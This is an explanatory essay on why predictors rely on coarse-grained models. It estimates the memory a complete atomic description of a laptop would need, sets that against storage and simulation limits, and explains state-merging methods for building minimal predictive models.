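# Predicting a device without modelling its atoms: coarse-grained hypotheses and the memory cost of a complete description

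## The question: how a small model can predict a large system

A person typing on a laptop can predict that pressing the J key will put a letter j on the screen. She is nearly always right, even though she knows almost nothing about the laptop's atoms. She relies on a coarse-grained hypothesis, which describes the laptop in only enough detail to predict the behaviour that interests her. Every agent, meaning anything that forms expectations about the world and acts on them, must rely on such hypotheses, because a complete description of an everyday object would take up more memory than any agent has. It is harder to explain why these hypotheses predict as well as they do.

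The laptop user's knowledge fits in a few lines. She knows that the machine is on, a text editor is open, the cursor is in the document, caps lock is off, and each letter key types its own letter. She may also know that the battery is half full and that the J key sometimes sticks.

She does not know how the keyboard registers a press, what code the processor then runs, or which of its transistors switch. She also does not know how many atoms the laptop contains, or the position and speed of any one of them. These atomic details differ between two laptops of the same model, and within one laptop from one microsecond to the next, but her prediction is the same in every case.

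### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from information theory and statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the properties of bulk matter from its particles.

| Term | Meaning | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate | A complete specification of a physical system, down to every particle | Where every atom and electron in the machine is at one instant, and how each is moving |
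| Macrostate | A set of microstates treated as one because they share the values of a few chosen quantities | "Editor open, caps lock off": every atomic arrangement that fits those words |
| Coarse-graining | A rule that maps each detailed state to a less detailed one, so that many detailed states share one description | Reading any voltage close to zero on a wire as a logical 0 |
| Bit | The answer to one yes-or-no question, and so the unit of memory | Whether caps lock is on |
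| Entropy (in bits) | The average number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out the actual state from those still possible | Two bits, if any of four programs may be in front with equal chance |
| Hypothesis | A candidate account of a system from which one can draw predictions | "Each letter key types its own letter" |
| Behaviour | The relation between what someone does to a system and what she can then observe of it, at a stated precision | Press J, and a j appears within a tenth of a second |

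Entropy has an exact formula. If state *i* has probability *pᵢ*, then the entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. Suppose that one of the four programs is in front half of the time, another a quarter of the time, and the remaining two an eighth of the time each. The entropy then drops from 2 bits to 1.75, because someone who asks about the likeliest program first will often finish after one question. (With less tidy probabilities the best scheme of questions takes slightly more than *H* on average, though never a whole question more.)

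The same formula measures how much information a macrostate leaves out. If *W* equally likely microstates fit the description "editor open, caps lock off", someone who knows only the description needs another log₂ *W* bits to identify the microstate. A toy machine of *N* atoms, each independently in one of two conditions, has 2ᴺ microstates, so the missing information is *N* bits, one per atom. Real atoms have many more than two possible conditions, so the number of bits per atom is larger.

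The definition of behaviour includes the phrase "at a stated precision" because whether a small model can predict a system depends on the precision required. The user's hypothesis can predict which letter appears, but not the exact brightness of each pixel to six decimal places. The emphasis on behaviour over material has a history in cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication. *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, a summary of a textbook by one of the field's founders, describes cybernetics as a theory of how machines behave that treats their material as irrelevant. Ashby counted any well-defined condition of a system as a state if an observer could recognise it when it occurred again. An observer could easily recognise "caps lock on", but nobody could recognise a recurrence of a laptop's microstate.

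### The argument from memory

The case that an agent must use coarse-grained hypotheses is short:

1. A complete specification of the laptop has to record something about each atom, so the memory it takes grows in proportion to the number of atoms.
2. The memory of any agent that uses the laptop is far smaller than that.
3. An agent can hold a hypothesis only if the hypothesis fits in its memory.
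4. So every hypothesis that the agent can hold omits almost everything that a complete specification would contain.

The next section gives the figures, but the argument only requires the gap to be enormous. Notebooks and hard disks do little to close it, since they use many atoms to store each bit.

The claim about proportional growth has an exception. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, an essay on agents whose map of the world is smaller than the world, allows that a system might have a symmetry that permits a perfect compressed description. For example, a flawless, motionless crystal could be fully described by one cell and the instruction to repeat it. The silicon in a laptop's chip comes fairly close to that pattern, but heat makes each atom jiggle in its own way, and no short rule reproduces all of the jiggling. The essay's own example is the streets of New York City, where the author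 also expects no such shortcut at the level of atoms.

If anything, the argument understates the difficulty. The user has never measured the atoms, so a single complete specification would help her only if it happened to be the true one. The standard Bayesian way to handle this ignorance is to list all the possibilities, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. If she did this at the level of atoms and wrote out each possibility in full, she would have to store every microstate the laptop might be in, and she cannot store even one.

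### Necessary is not the same as adequate

All of this concerns what an agent must leave out. It gives no reason to expect that whatever remains will predict anything.

The user could fill her entire memory with a hypothesis about the exact positions of some atoms in a speck of dust under the hinge, but it would not help her predict anything about the letter j. So the memory limit does not separate useful small hypotheses from useless ones.

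There may also be no useful coarse hypotheses to pick. A device could look like a laptop but show one of two letters depending on the exact arrangement of all its atoms, just as whether a sum is odd or even depends on every number in it. Nobody could hold a complete specification of this device or of a real laptop, so the memory argument applies equally to both, and anyone predicting either would have to use coarse hypotheses. For this device those hypotheses would be useless, because even a person who knew every atom except one, and had no clue about that one, could predict the letter no better than by tossing a coin.

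Whether a coarse hypothesis is adequate therefore depends on how the system's behaviour relates to its internal state and, for a manufactured device, on how its designers built it. One contributor to *prediction and capacity to represent*, an online discussion of when one system can model another, wrote that modelling a system from its inputs and outputs may or may not produce a smaller model that represents it perfectly. According to the same contributor, a model made only by copying the system's internal parts will be as complex as the original.

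Two examples in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* show that a small description can be adequate for different reasons. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely from a few summary figures, such as the number of particles and their average energy, because enormous numbers of particles naturally average out. An engineer can ignore nearly everything about a group of transistors and treat them as a NAND gate, a circuit that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, because people arranged the transistors so that 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts would both count as zero. Even then, noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output.

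Whether a model is adequate also depends on the question. A driver can use a street map to find the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum, but not to find potholes. Similarly, the laptop user's hypothesis is excellent for predicting which letter will appear but close to useless for predicting when the battery will fail.

### Where the question comes from

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea of a complete description its classic form in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough to calculate with these data. It would be uncertain of nothing and would know the future as well as the past. Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence,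 so people reason with probabilities, which depend partly on what they know and partly on what they do not.

Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace granted it whatever capacity it needed and did not ask how much memory the data would take. His own prime example of prediction needed no such capacity. The astronomer Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the path of Halley's comet and announced that it would pass closest to the Sun toward the beginning of April 1759. The comet did return that year. His calculation included a handful of bodies and none of the comet's molecules. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves just as lawfully as a planet, and that the two differ only in our ignorance. He was probably right about the laws, but he overlooked how little Clairaut lost by not knowing about the molecules.

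Nearly two centuries later, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, explicitly raised the problem of storage in the essay *Reductionism*, using the example of a Boeing 747. A computer that models the airflow around the plane might not use a single bit of its memory to represent a quark, although the plane consists of quarks and other elementary particles. A quark-level model would take absurdly long to run, and all the computers in the world in 2008 could not together have stored it. *Reducing Agents*, an essay on when abstractions break down, makes the same point about a computer. One could describe the computer quark by quark, but each step up to a coarser level greatly reduces the computation needed, with some loss of accuracy.

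Yudkowsky used the 747 to argue that having several levels is a feature of our descriptions. An engineer's model includes wings and lift explicitly, whereas a model made up only of particle fields would contain them implicitly, as facts that someone could work out. His follow-up, *Reductive Reference*, contrasts maps, which have many levels, with the territory, which has one.

Yudkowsky had claimed that the quark model would predict better than the aerodynamic one if anyone could run it. Some commenters replied that this claim can't be tested because nobody can run the quark model. Another cited the physicist Robert Laughlin, who has argued that higher-level phenomena are often insensitive to what lies beneath them. The commenter's example was the statistical mechanics of gases, which hardly changed when physicists began treating atoms as quantum objects instead of hard balls. These objections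 don't affect the point about memory, and the gas example supports the use of coarse hypotheses, because a description that stays nearly the same when the theory of atoms changes cannot depend much on the details of atoms.

Yudkowsky had written that the scale of a map is a fact about the map. The commenter Joshua Fox replied that something in the real world makes it tractable to create the map at all. This seems to complete Yudkowsky's point, because the existence of a good small map of the 747 is a fact about the 747. The imaginary laptop with the odd-or-even screen has no such map.

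Another commenter, JulianMorrison, gave the example of a compact disc, which is similar to the laptop. About four things matter in a disc: a person can pick it up, it fits a standard box, it fits a standard tray, and its pits encode a certain block of data. Another disc with those properties will do just as well, however different its atoms. A simulation of every atom in the disc would use nearly all of its computation on differences that don't matter to a listener.

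Researchers studying rational agents took up the problem a decade later. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published *Embedded World-Models*, part of a series that Demski and Garrabrant then collected into a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). The paper compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, which would have to include her own mind. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, but people and machines are in Emmy's position.

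*Embedded Agency* presents high-level models, which describe the world in terms of things like tables and chairs, as something Emmy needs and current theory does not properly explain. She would have several models of the same world at different levels of accuracy. Limited processing power would force her to use the rough ones most of the time, so she would have to decide when to switch to a finer one. A laptop user makes this switch when the J key stops working and she begins to think about switches and crumbs instead of letters. The levels also do not line up exactly, and a contradiction between them might be harmless approximation or a sign that one of the models is badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that standard probabilistic reasoning does not explain any of this very well. Their paper is a survey of open problems, so it does not offer an explanation either.

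*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* was a reply to them. It claims that most of the problems in the survey come down to abstraction, which means throwing information away while keeping the ability to answer some questions reliably. It presents this as an intuition and does not try to prove it. The laptop user somehow manages two of the tasks on the essay's list every day: finding out which questions about a system a much smaller map can answer, and building the map that discards as much as possible while still answering them.

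## How much memory a complete specification would take

A complete specification of an ordinary laptop would take about 10²⁶ bits. All the world's storage devices in 2021 could together have held less than a thousandth of that. Anyone can check the estimate using the laptop's weight, a couple of figures from chemistry tables and the formula for entropy.

### Counting the atoms and the bits

Laptop makers publish some of the inputs. Apple's *Product Environmental Report MacBook Air with M4 chip* (2025) lists aluminium for the enclosure, steel around the battery and keyboard, glass for the display, copper in the circuit boards, and smaller amounts of tin, gold, cobalt, lithium and rare earth elements. Apple's *Environmental Report* (2017) gives the weight of the aluminium in an earlier 13-inch model as 545 grams. A laptop of this kind weighs about 1.3 kilograms.

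A mole of any element contains 6.02 × 10²³ atoms (Avogadro's number), and a mole of aluminium weighs 27 grams. The 545 grams are about 20 moles, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ atoms.

The number of bits per atom comes from a measurement of heat. Chemists warm a sample from near absolute zero, divide each small amount of heat it absorbs by the temperature at that moment, and add up the results. The total is the sample's entropy, which is 28.3 joules per kelvin for a mole of aluminium at room temperature. In statistical mechanics, entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *W* is the number of microstates the sample might be in. Identifying the actual microstate takes log₂ *W* bits, which equals *S* divided by *k* ln 2. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) uses the same conversion to calculate how much a computer could store.

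For a mole, the gas constant *R* = 8.314 replaces *k*, and *R* ln 2 is 5.76. Dividing 28.3 by 5.76 gives 4.9 bits per atom. Each atom in the previous section's toy machine had two possible conditions, which take one bit to specify. A real aluminium atom at room temperature adds as much uncertainty as about thirty equally likely conditions would, mostly because it vibrates around its place in the crystal.

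The aluminium in the 2017 laptop therefore accounts for about 6 × 10²⁵ bits. The easiest way to include everything else is to treat all 1.3 kilograms as aluminium, which gives 2.9 × 10²⁵ atoms and 1.4 × 10²⁶ bits. This introduces little error, because heavier atoms tend to have more entropy each but a gram contains fewer of them. Copper has about half as many bits per gram as aluminium, and silicon about two-thirds. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter contains around 10²⁵ nuclei, which agrees with the atom count.

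The tabulated entropies leave a little out. Natural copper contains two isotopes in a ratio of about 69 to 31. Recording which isotope sits in each place would take another 0.9 bits per atom by the entropy formula, which chemists ignore by convention. The disordered arrangement of atoms in glass stays fixed however cold the sample gets, so heat measurements don't detect it. Corrections of this size don't change the order of magnitude of the memory needed.

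A one-terabyte drive stores 8 × 10¹² bits, so a specification of the laptop would fill about 18 trillion copies of the laptop's own drive. A human brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ synapses, so at several bits per synapse it would hold less than 10¹⁶ bits. *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, from the market research firm IDC, puts the world's installed storage capacity in 2021 at 7.9 zettabytes, or about 6 × 10²² bits. That is enough to specify 0.6 grams of aluminium, less than the mass of a paper clip. Capacity has grown since then, but ten times as much would specify only 6 grams.

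### Why no shorthand brings the cost down

The memory needed is proportional to the number of atoms because entropy is extensive, meaning that twice as much material has twice the entropy. Suppose one block of metal has *W*₁ possible microstates and another has *W*₂. Any microstate of the first can occur with any microstate of the second, so the pair has *W*₁ × *W*₂. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the number of bits needed for the pair is the sum of the bits needed for each block.

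Atoms in a block push on their neighbours, so knowing how one atom moves helps predict how the next one moves. This lowers the number of bits needed per atom. But the influence fades over a short distance, so a block twice as large still needs about twice as many bits. The figure of 4.9 already includes this reduction, because it comes from heat measurements made while the atoms were pushing on each other.

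Compressing the description, as a computer compresses a file, would almost certainly save very little memory. If a macrostate leaves *n* bits open, 2ⁿ microstates fit it. A complete description is a string of 0s and 1s that belongs to only one microstate, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings shorter than *n* − *k* bits. So fewer than one microstate in 2ᵏ has a description that saves more than *k* bits. For example, fewer than one in a million has a description that saves more than 20 of the 10²⁶ bits.

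Changing the notation doesn't avoid this memory requirement, because a notation can only shorten the descriptions of some microstates by lengthening those of others. Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, which is very unusual among all possible grids of pixels. But heat makes nearly every microstate that fits the macrostate about equally likely, so the actual one is almost certainly among the many with no short description.

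The exceptions are materials in which heat has little effect. The flawless, motionless crystal of the previous section is the extreme case, and a real crystal approaches it near absolute zero. Every atom is then in its lowest-energy condition and only one microstate is left, so the entropy is practically zero. Recording the number of repeats takes very little memory, since even the number of atoms in a laptop can be written in 85 bits. Diamond comes fairly close to this at room temperature because its bonds are so stiff that ordinary warmth hardly disturbs the atoms. Its tabulated entropy works out at 0.4 bits per atom. The memory needed to describe a diamond still grows in proportion to its size, though, and laptops are made mostly of other materials.

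A programmer would probably store six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. At 64 bits per number, this takes 384 bits per atom, nearly eighty times the entropy figure, and 1.1 × 10²⁸ bits for the laptop. Most of this capacity is for describing situations that the macrostate already rules out, such as an atom of the hinge being on the other side of the room. Quantum mechanics also limits how sharply an atom can have a position and a velocity at the same time, so digits beyond that limit describe differences that don't exist.

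### The quantum state

This limit on sharpness makes the entropy count finite. But quantum mechanics also allows a kind of specification that takes much more memory.

A particle can have two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, such as spin up and spin down. A collection of *n* such particles has 2ⁿ distinguishable states, so specifying which one it is in takes *n* bits, as with the toy machine. The entropy count for the laptop is a memory requirement of this kind, and it grows in proportion to the number of particles.

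A quantum system can also be in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of distinguishable states. The weights are called amplitudes, and a general superposition of *n* two-state particles has 2ⁿ of them. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*The Science Behind Modeling Materials at the Atomic Scale* (Sargent) illustrates the same growth with electrons in a small box. If one electron could be in any of 1,000 positions, describing its state takes 1,000 amplitudes. Two electrons take a million, because each position of one can occur with each position of the other. The 26 electrons in an iron atom take 10⁷⁸.

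The argument from memory needs only the smaller count. For a laptop at a steady temperature, the probabilities of its distinguishable energy states are enough to predict any measurement on it, so the complete list of amplitudes would add nothing. An observer also cannot recover all the amplitudes of a general state. The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring *n* two-state particles can recover at most *n* bits of stored information. Requiring a complete specification to include every amplitude would make the case for coarse-grained hypotheses much stronger.

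Physicists who calculate the properties of materials don't list amplitudes either. As Sargent describes, Walter Kohn showed that they can use the density of the electrons instead, which is one number at each point in space however many electrons there are. His density-functional theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows one of its ingredients exactly, so researchers approximate it. A bigger object still needs more points, so the memory required grows at least in proportion to the object's size. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the method with proportional growth to 100 million atoms. The laptop has about 300 million billion times as many.

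### How much a kilogram could store

A physical object could hold a laptop's complete specification. Lloyd asked how much memory the laws of physics allow in an "ultimate laptop", his name for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, roughly like a conventional laptop.

The number of distinguishable states an object can be in limits the number of bits it can store, so Lloyd looked for the greatest entropy that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could have. The computer would have to turn all its matter into energy to reach this maximum. Lloyd treated the litre as a box of radiation with energy *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Its temperature would be nearly 600 million degrees, and its entropy corresponds to 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd compared the contents of this memory to a thermonuclear explosion and didn't expect anyone to build it.

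A more general limit, the Bekenstein bound, is 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits for a region of radius *R* with energy *E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, this is about 10⁴² bits.

| What is being counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| A one-terabyte drive | 8 × 10¹² |
| The world's installed storage in 2021 | 6 × 10²² |
| The laptop's microstate, by entropy | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
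| The laptop's atoms, at six 64-bit numbers each | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 2 × 10³¹ |

The ultimate laptop could hold the microstates of about 150,000 ordinary laptops. A less extreme memory would store one bit on each atom. Lloyd saw no physical reason why a computer couldn't do this, and small quantum computers had already done it when he wrote. But the ordinary laptop has 4.9 bits of entropy per atom, so such a memory made from the same material would need about five atoms for each atom it described, and would weigh between six and seven kilograms.

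Real memory is far less dense than this. According to Lloyd, a laptop in 2000 could store about 10¹⁰ bits and used billions of electrons to register each one. Engineers accept this redundancy because it makes the bits stable and the machines practical to manufacture. Drive capacity has since grown almost a thousandfold but is still 13 orders of magnitude short.

### A short program can need a large memory

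Predicting a system atom by atom requires writing down the laws and the initial state, and holding the current state in working memory while the model runs. These three things can take vastly different amounts of memory.

The laws can be very cheap. Tchipev, Seckler and colleagues (2019), in *TweTriS*, simulated about 21 trillion atoms of a simple liquid, using a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance *r*:

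*U*(*r*) = 4ε[(σ/*r*)¹² − (σ/*r*)⁶]

Here σ sets the size of the atoms and ε sets how strongly they attract. Atoms repel each other when they are too close and attract when they are a little further apart. Newton's laws of motion determine how the atoms move under these forces, so all of the physics can be written in a few lines.

The memory needed to specify the initial state depends on how the atoms are arranged. A programmer could place them all on a regular grid with one or two more lines of code, but to start from the arrangement in a real drop of liquid, she would have to list the atoms one at a time.

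Tchipev and colleagues reduced the working memory for their simulation to 32 bytes per atom, with 12 for the position, 12 for the velocity and 8 for a number that identifies the atom. For 21 trillion atoms, that comes to about 670 terabytes. Their computer, Hazel Hen in Stuttgart, had 964 terabytes.

Suppose the programmer starts from the grid and runs the program for a million steps. The atoms now look disordered, but they still have a very short description: "run this program for a million steps". To get a prediction from it, however, she has to run the program, which takes the 670 terabytes of memory.

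This also answers an objection to the counting argument. If the laws of physics are short and the universe began in a simple state, then the laws, that state and a pointer to one laptop at one moment might together form a short description of the laptop's atoms. But no agent could use that description, because it would have to simulate the universe to find out about the laptop. Lloyd argues in *Computational capacity of the universe* that an accurate simulation of the universe's evolution needs at least as many bits as the universe has available. The description also may not be short, because in quantum mechanics the same laws and starting state lead to many possible outcomes, and a pointer to the ones that happened could take as many bits as the description saved.

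### Precision and chaos

The memory required also depends on how far ahead the prediction extends. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ grows exponentially, to roughly δe^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ measures how fast nearby starting points move apart. To keep the final error below a fixed size, the predictor must shrink the initial error by a factor of e^(λ*t*), which takes another λ*t*/ln 2 bits for each quantity whose errors grow this way. Each extra second of prediction therefore requires the same number of extra digits. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes the growth of error as ignorance spreading leftward through the digits of a number, from the distant decimal places to the tenths and then past the decimal point.

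In the air inside a laptop, for example, a molecule travels about 200 times its own width between collisions. A small error in its predicted direction therefore shifts the point where it hits the next molecule, which causes a much larger error in the direction it leaves. Each collision multiplies the error by a few hundred, which uses up about eight binary digits of precision. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so it runs out of precision after six or seven collisions, or about a nanosecond. Even that is an overestimate, because a real molecule's position isn't definite to 53 binary digits.

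More than 10²⁶ air molecules hit the outside of the laptop every second, and each changes the motion of the atoms it strikes. A complete specification of the laptop would therefore go out of date almost at once, though the collisions need not affect which letter appears on the screen. To keep an atomic prediction accurate, the agent would have to specify the air in the room too, and soon whatever the air had touched.

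Some systems cannot always be predicted, even from a perfect specification. In 1990 Cris Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine in which the path of the ball carries out a computation. As Quanta Magazine explains, no general method can determine whether the ball will ever come out, because such a method would also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Moore's machine only works if the player can place the ball with infinite precision. A laptop has a finite number of parts and distinguishable states, so strictly speaking this kind of unpredictability doesn't apply to it. Limits on memory and measurement would stop someone trying to predict a laptop much earlier.

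### The largest simulations

Researchers do simulate matter atom by atom, but with far fewer atoms than a laptop contains. Tchipev and colleagues report that the largest simulation had 5 billion molecules in 2000, 320 billion atoms in 2006, a trillion in 2008 and just over 4 trillion in 2013. Their own simulation had 21 trillion. If those atoms were liquid xenon, they would fill a cube 11.8 micrometres wide, much narrower than a human hair. A laptop has over a trillion times as many atoms as this simulation.

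The record is a little hard to determine because simulations differ in how much they calculate for each atom. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs the Frontier supercomputer, described a simulation of nearly half a trillion atoms as the largest ever. Tchipev and colleagues had already simulated about forty times as many, so Oak Ridge's claim can only be right for some narrower category. The atoms in that earlier simulation were about as simple as simulated atoms get, with no chemical bonds or electrons. More realistic forces take more computation. Chemistry World reported in 2020 that a team including Linfeng Zhang and Roberto Car had simulated up to 113 million copper atoms at close to quantum accuracy, for up to a few nanoseconds. They used machine learning to imitate the quantum calculation, which made it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Simulations using the same general approach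 have since exceeded a trillion atoms.

Between 2000 and 2019, the record number of atoms in a simulation doubled about every nineteen months. If that pace continued, a simulation in the 2080s would have as many atoms as a laptop. Lloyd called the similar trend in computer chips "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and no one knows whether the trend in simulations will continue.

Even then the simulation would be far too slow. Tchipev and colleagues moved their atoms forward by one femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, at each step. Their computer performed up to 189 billion atom updates per second, so each step took close to two minutes for all 21 trillion atoms, which made up a speck of liquid too small to see. A letter appears on the screen within about a tenth of a second of a key press. Simulating the speck for that tenth of a second would have taken them 350 million years.

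A simulation can split its atoms among many computers, but it has to run its time steps in order, because each step starts from the result of the one before. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025), a study of a widely used simulation program on the fastest supercomputers, found a ceiling of about 1,000 steps per second for two of the three force models it tested, regardless of the number of machines. The third, which allows chemical reactions, never exceeded 100. At 1,000 steps per second and one femtosecond per step, simulating the key press would take about 3,000 years.

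Some simulations handle far more atoms by leaving out detail. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations of the steel in nuclear reactor vessels that reached quadrillions of atoms. These assign the atoms to fixed sites in a crystal and follow only the occasional jumps between sites, so they ignore the constant vibration that makes up most of the entropy. They also save memory by storing mainly the defects, the places where the crystal departs from its regular pattern. The largest cover only about 10⁵ cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube less than a twentieth of a millimetre wide. Simulating one year of the steel's life would take about thirty years on a leading supercomputer.

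Han and colleagues wanted to predict how a whole vessel ages over decades. They trained a neural network to skip the jumps that lead nowhere, and on a single processor it covered the same simulated time 160 to 450 times faster than the older method. They still divided the vessel into small blocks and used a simulated sample of atoms to represent each block, rather than modelling every atom. So although they aimed to keep atomic detail, they had to use a coarse-grained hypothesis at the scale of an actual machine part.

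### What more memory would not supply

The figures show that no existing agent can hold a complete specification of a laptop, and the shortfall is so large that better estimates won't change this conclusion. They don't rule out such an agent, because a machine with several kilograms of memory, storing one bit per atom, would have enough room if it didn't also have to describe itself.

But its memory would start out empty, so it would have to find out what the laptop's atoms were doing before it could use a complete specification. Even Apple has nothing close to this information. Apple says in its 2025 report that it consistently identifies which substances make up over 80 percent of a MacBook Air by mass, but that doesn't include where the atoms are.

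The minimum energy needed to record the answers would be modest. According to Rolf Landauer's principle, which Lloyd also uses, erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Clearing 1.4 × 10²⁶ bits to make room for a new snapshot would therefore release at least 400 kilojoules at room temperature, roughly the energy in two charges of a laptop battery.

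Time is a much bigger problem. Reading the laptop's microstate once would take more than four million years at a trillion bits per second, the rate Lloyd uses to illustrate the difficulty of reading such a large memory. An atom in a solid completes a vibration in about a ten-trillionth of a second, so the first atom would have moved by the time the agent reached the second. The agent would therefore have to measure practically all of them at once. Measuring the atoms would also disturb them, because to locate an atom more finely than the width of its vibration, the agent has to hit it with something, such as an X-ray, that changes its velocity.

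An agent with enormous memory but no such measurements would know only what the laptop's user knows, that the editor is open and caps lock is off. About 2 to the power of 10²⁶ microstates fit that description. The agent could pick one at random, store it in full and simulate what happens when someone presses J. If nearly all the microstates lead to a j on the screen, nearly any pick will give the right answer, so the stored detail contributes nothing. If different microstates lead to different letters, the simulation's result is only a guess.

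## The smallest model that predicts as well as the full one

Some details inside a device never affect what it does, so a model can leave them out and predict exactly as well. Two internal states are predictively equivalent if the device would behave the same way starting from either one, for every sequence of inputs, however long. Merging all equivalent states gives the smallest exact model of the device. The size of this model depends on the device's behaviour, not on how many parts the device has.

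### A button, a lamp and a hidden counter

Imagine a box with one button, one lamp and an internal counter that runs from 0 to 7. Each press adds one, and a press at 7 returns the counter to 0. The counter has eight states, so a full model of the box takes three bits of memory.

Suppose the lamp is lit whenever the count is odd. A box at 3 and a box at 5 both have their lamps lit. One press takes them to 4 and 6, where both lamps are dark, and the lamps will still match after any number of further presses. The same is true of any two odd counts and any two even counts. The eight states therefore merge into two, and the model needs one bit. The user can read that bit off the lamp, so she doesn't have to remember anything.

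Now suppose that the lamp lights on every fourth press instead, when the count reaches 4 or returns to 0. It is dark at 1, 2 and 3, but these states are not equivalent, because the lamp lights after three more presses from 1, two from 2 and one from 3. Counts that differ by 4, such as 1 and 5, always behave alike, so the eight states merge into four, which take two bits to store. Three of the four look the same from outside, so the user has to remember how many times she has pressed the button since the lamp was last lit.

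If the lamp lit only on every eighth press, no two states would be equivalent, and the model would need all three bits.

If we add a thousand two-position switches to the box, the button may flip them and they may flip each other, but they never affect the counter or the lamp. The box now has 8 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a full model takes 1,003 bits. But two states that differ only in their switches will always produce the same light after the same presses, so they merge. The smallest model of the every-fourth-press box still has four states and takes two bits. It would be the same size if the box contained, instead of the switches, 10²⁶ bits of atomic detail that never affected the lamp.

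### Finding the states to merge

The merging rule refers to every possible sequence of inputs, and there are infinitely many. For a machine with finitely many states, a short procedure published by the mathematician Edward Moore in 1956 settles the matter anyway:

1. Put two states in the same group if the device's visible output is the same in both.
2. For each input, look up which group each state moves to. If two states in one group move to different groups, separate them.
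3. Repeat step 2 until a pass separates nothing.
4. Replace each group with a single state.

On the box whose lamp lights on every fourth press, it runs as follows:

| Pass | Groups of counts |
|---|---|
| Start | {0, 4} lit; {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7} dark |
| 1 | {0, 4}; {3, 7}; {1, 2, 5, 6} |
| 2 | {0, 4}; {3, 7}; {2, 6}; {1, 5} |
| 3 | No change |

In the first pass, a press lights the lamp from counts 3 and 7 but from no other dark count, so 3 and 7 get their own group. In the second pass, a press moves 2 and 6 into that group but not 1 and 5, so these two pairs split into separate groups.

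After *k* passes, two states share a group exactly when no sequence of *k* or fewer inputs distinguishes them. Once a pass splits no group, the procedure can stop, because the next pass would start from the same groups and give the same result. Every earlier pass adds at least one group, and eight states can form at most eight groups. Any difference between two states of the counter must therefore show up within six presses.

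However, the procedure needs a list of all the states, which would have about 10³⁰² entries for the box with a thousand switches. An agent that had to list every state before merging any could never begin merging them. An engineer with a wiring diagram could see that the switches aren't connected to the lamp and ignore them from the start.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way around this in the late 1950s, in their work on machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. They compared input histories instead of internal states. Two histories are equivalent if any further sequence of inputs leads to the same output after either one. If the box starts from a count of 0, three presses are equivalent to seven, and to 1,003. The histories fall into four classes, so the smallest machine with this behaviour has four states.

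The smallest machine has exactly one state for each class. A machine with fewer states would reach the same state after two histories that are not equivalent. It would then respond identically to every continuation, although the correct outputs differ for at least one. One state per class is enough because the current class and the next input determine the next class.

Some behaviours have infinitely many classes, so no finite machine can produce them. An example is a lamp that lights on presses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The gaps between square numbers keep growing, so no two histories of different lengths have the same future.

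### Devices that behave partly by chance

In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young extended the idea to processes that involve chance. According to Cosma Shalizi's survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, their method grew out of Nerode's way of classing histories. They put two histories in the same class if both give the same probabilities for every possible future:

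Pr(future | history 1) = Pr(future | history 2)

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) describes how to build these classes of histories, called causal states, in stages. The method first groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation, then splits those groups using the probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. This is Moore's procedure with probabilities in place of definite outputs.

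A fair coin controls a lamp. Each toss decides whether the lamp is next dark for one second or lit for two, so every lit stretch lasts an even number of seconds. To predict the lamp, even an observer who has watched it for hours needs to know only whether the current lit stretch has lasted an odd number of seconds so far. If it has, the lamp will be lit in the next second. Otherwise, the chance that it will be lit is one half. The process therefore has two causal states.

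Barnett and Crutchfield point out in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) that no finite Markov chain can represent this process. This means no fixed number of recent observations is always enough to predict it, because a lit stretch may be longer than any window the observer chooses. Yet the answer to one yes-or-no question can replace the entire history. The observer can easily update that answer after each observation and then forget the observation, because the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state.

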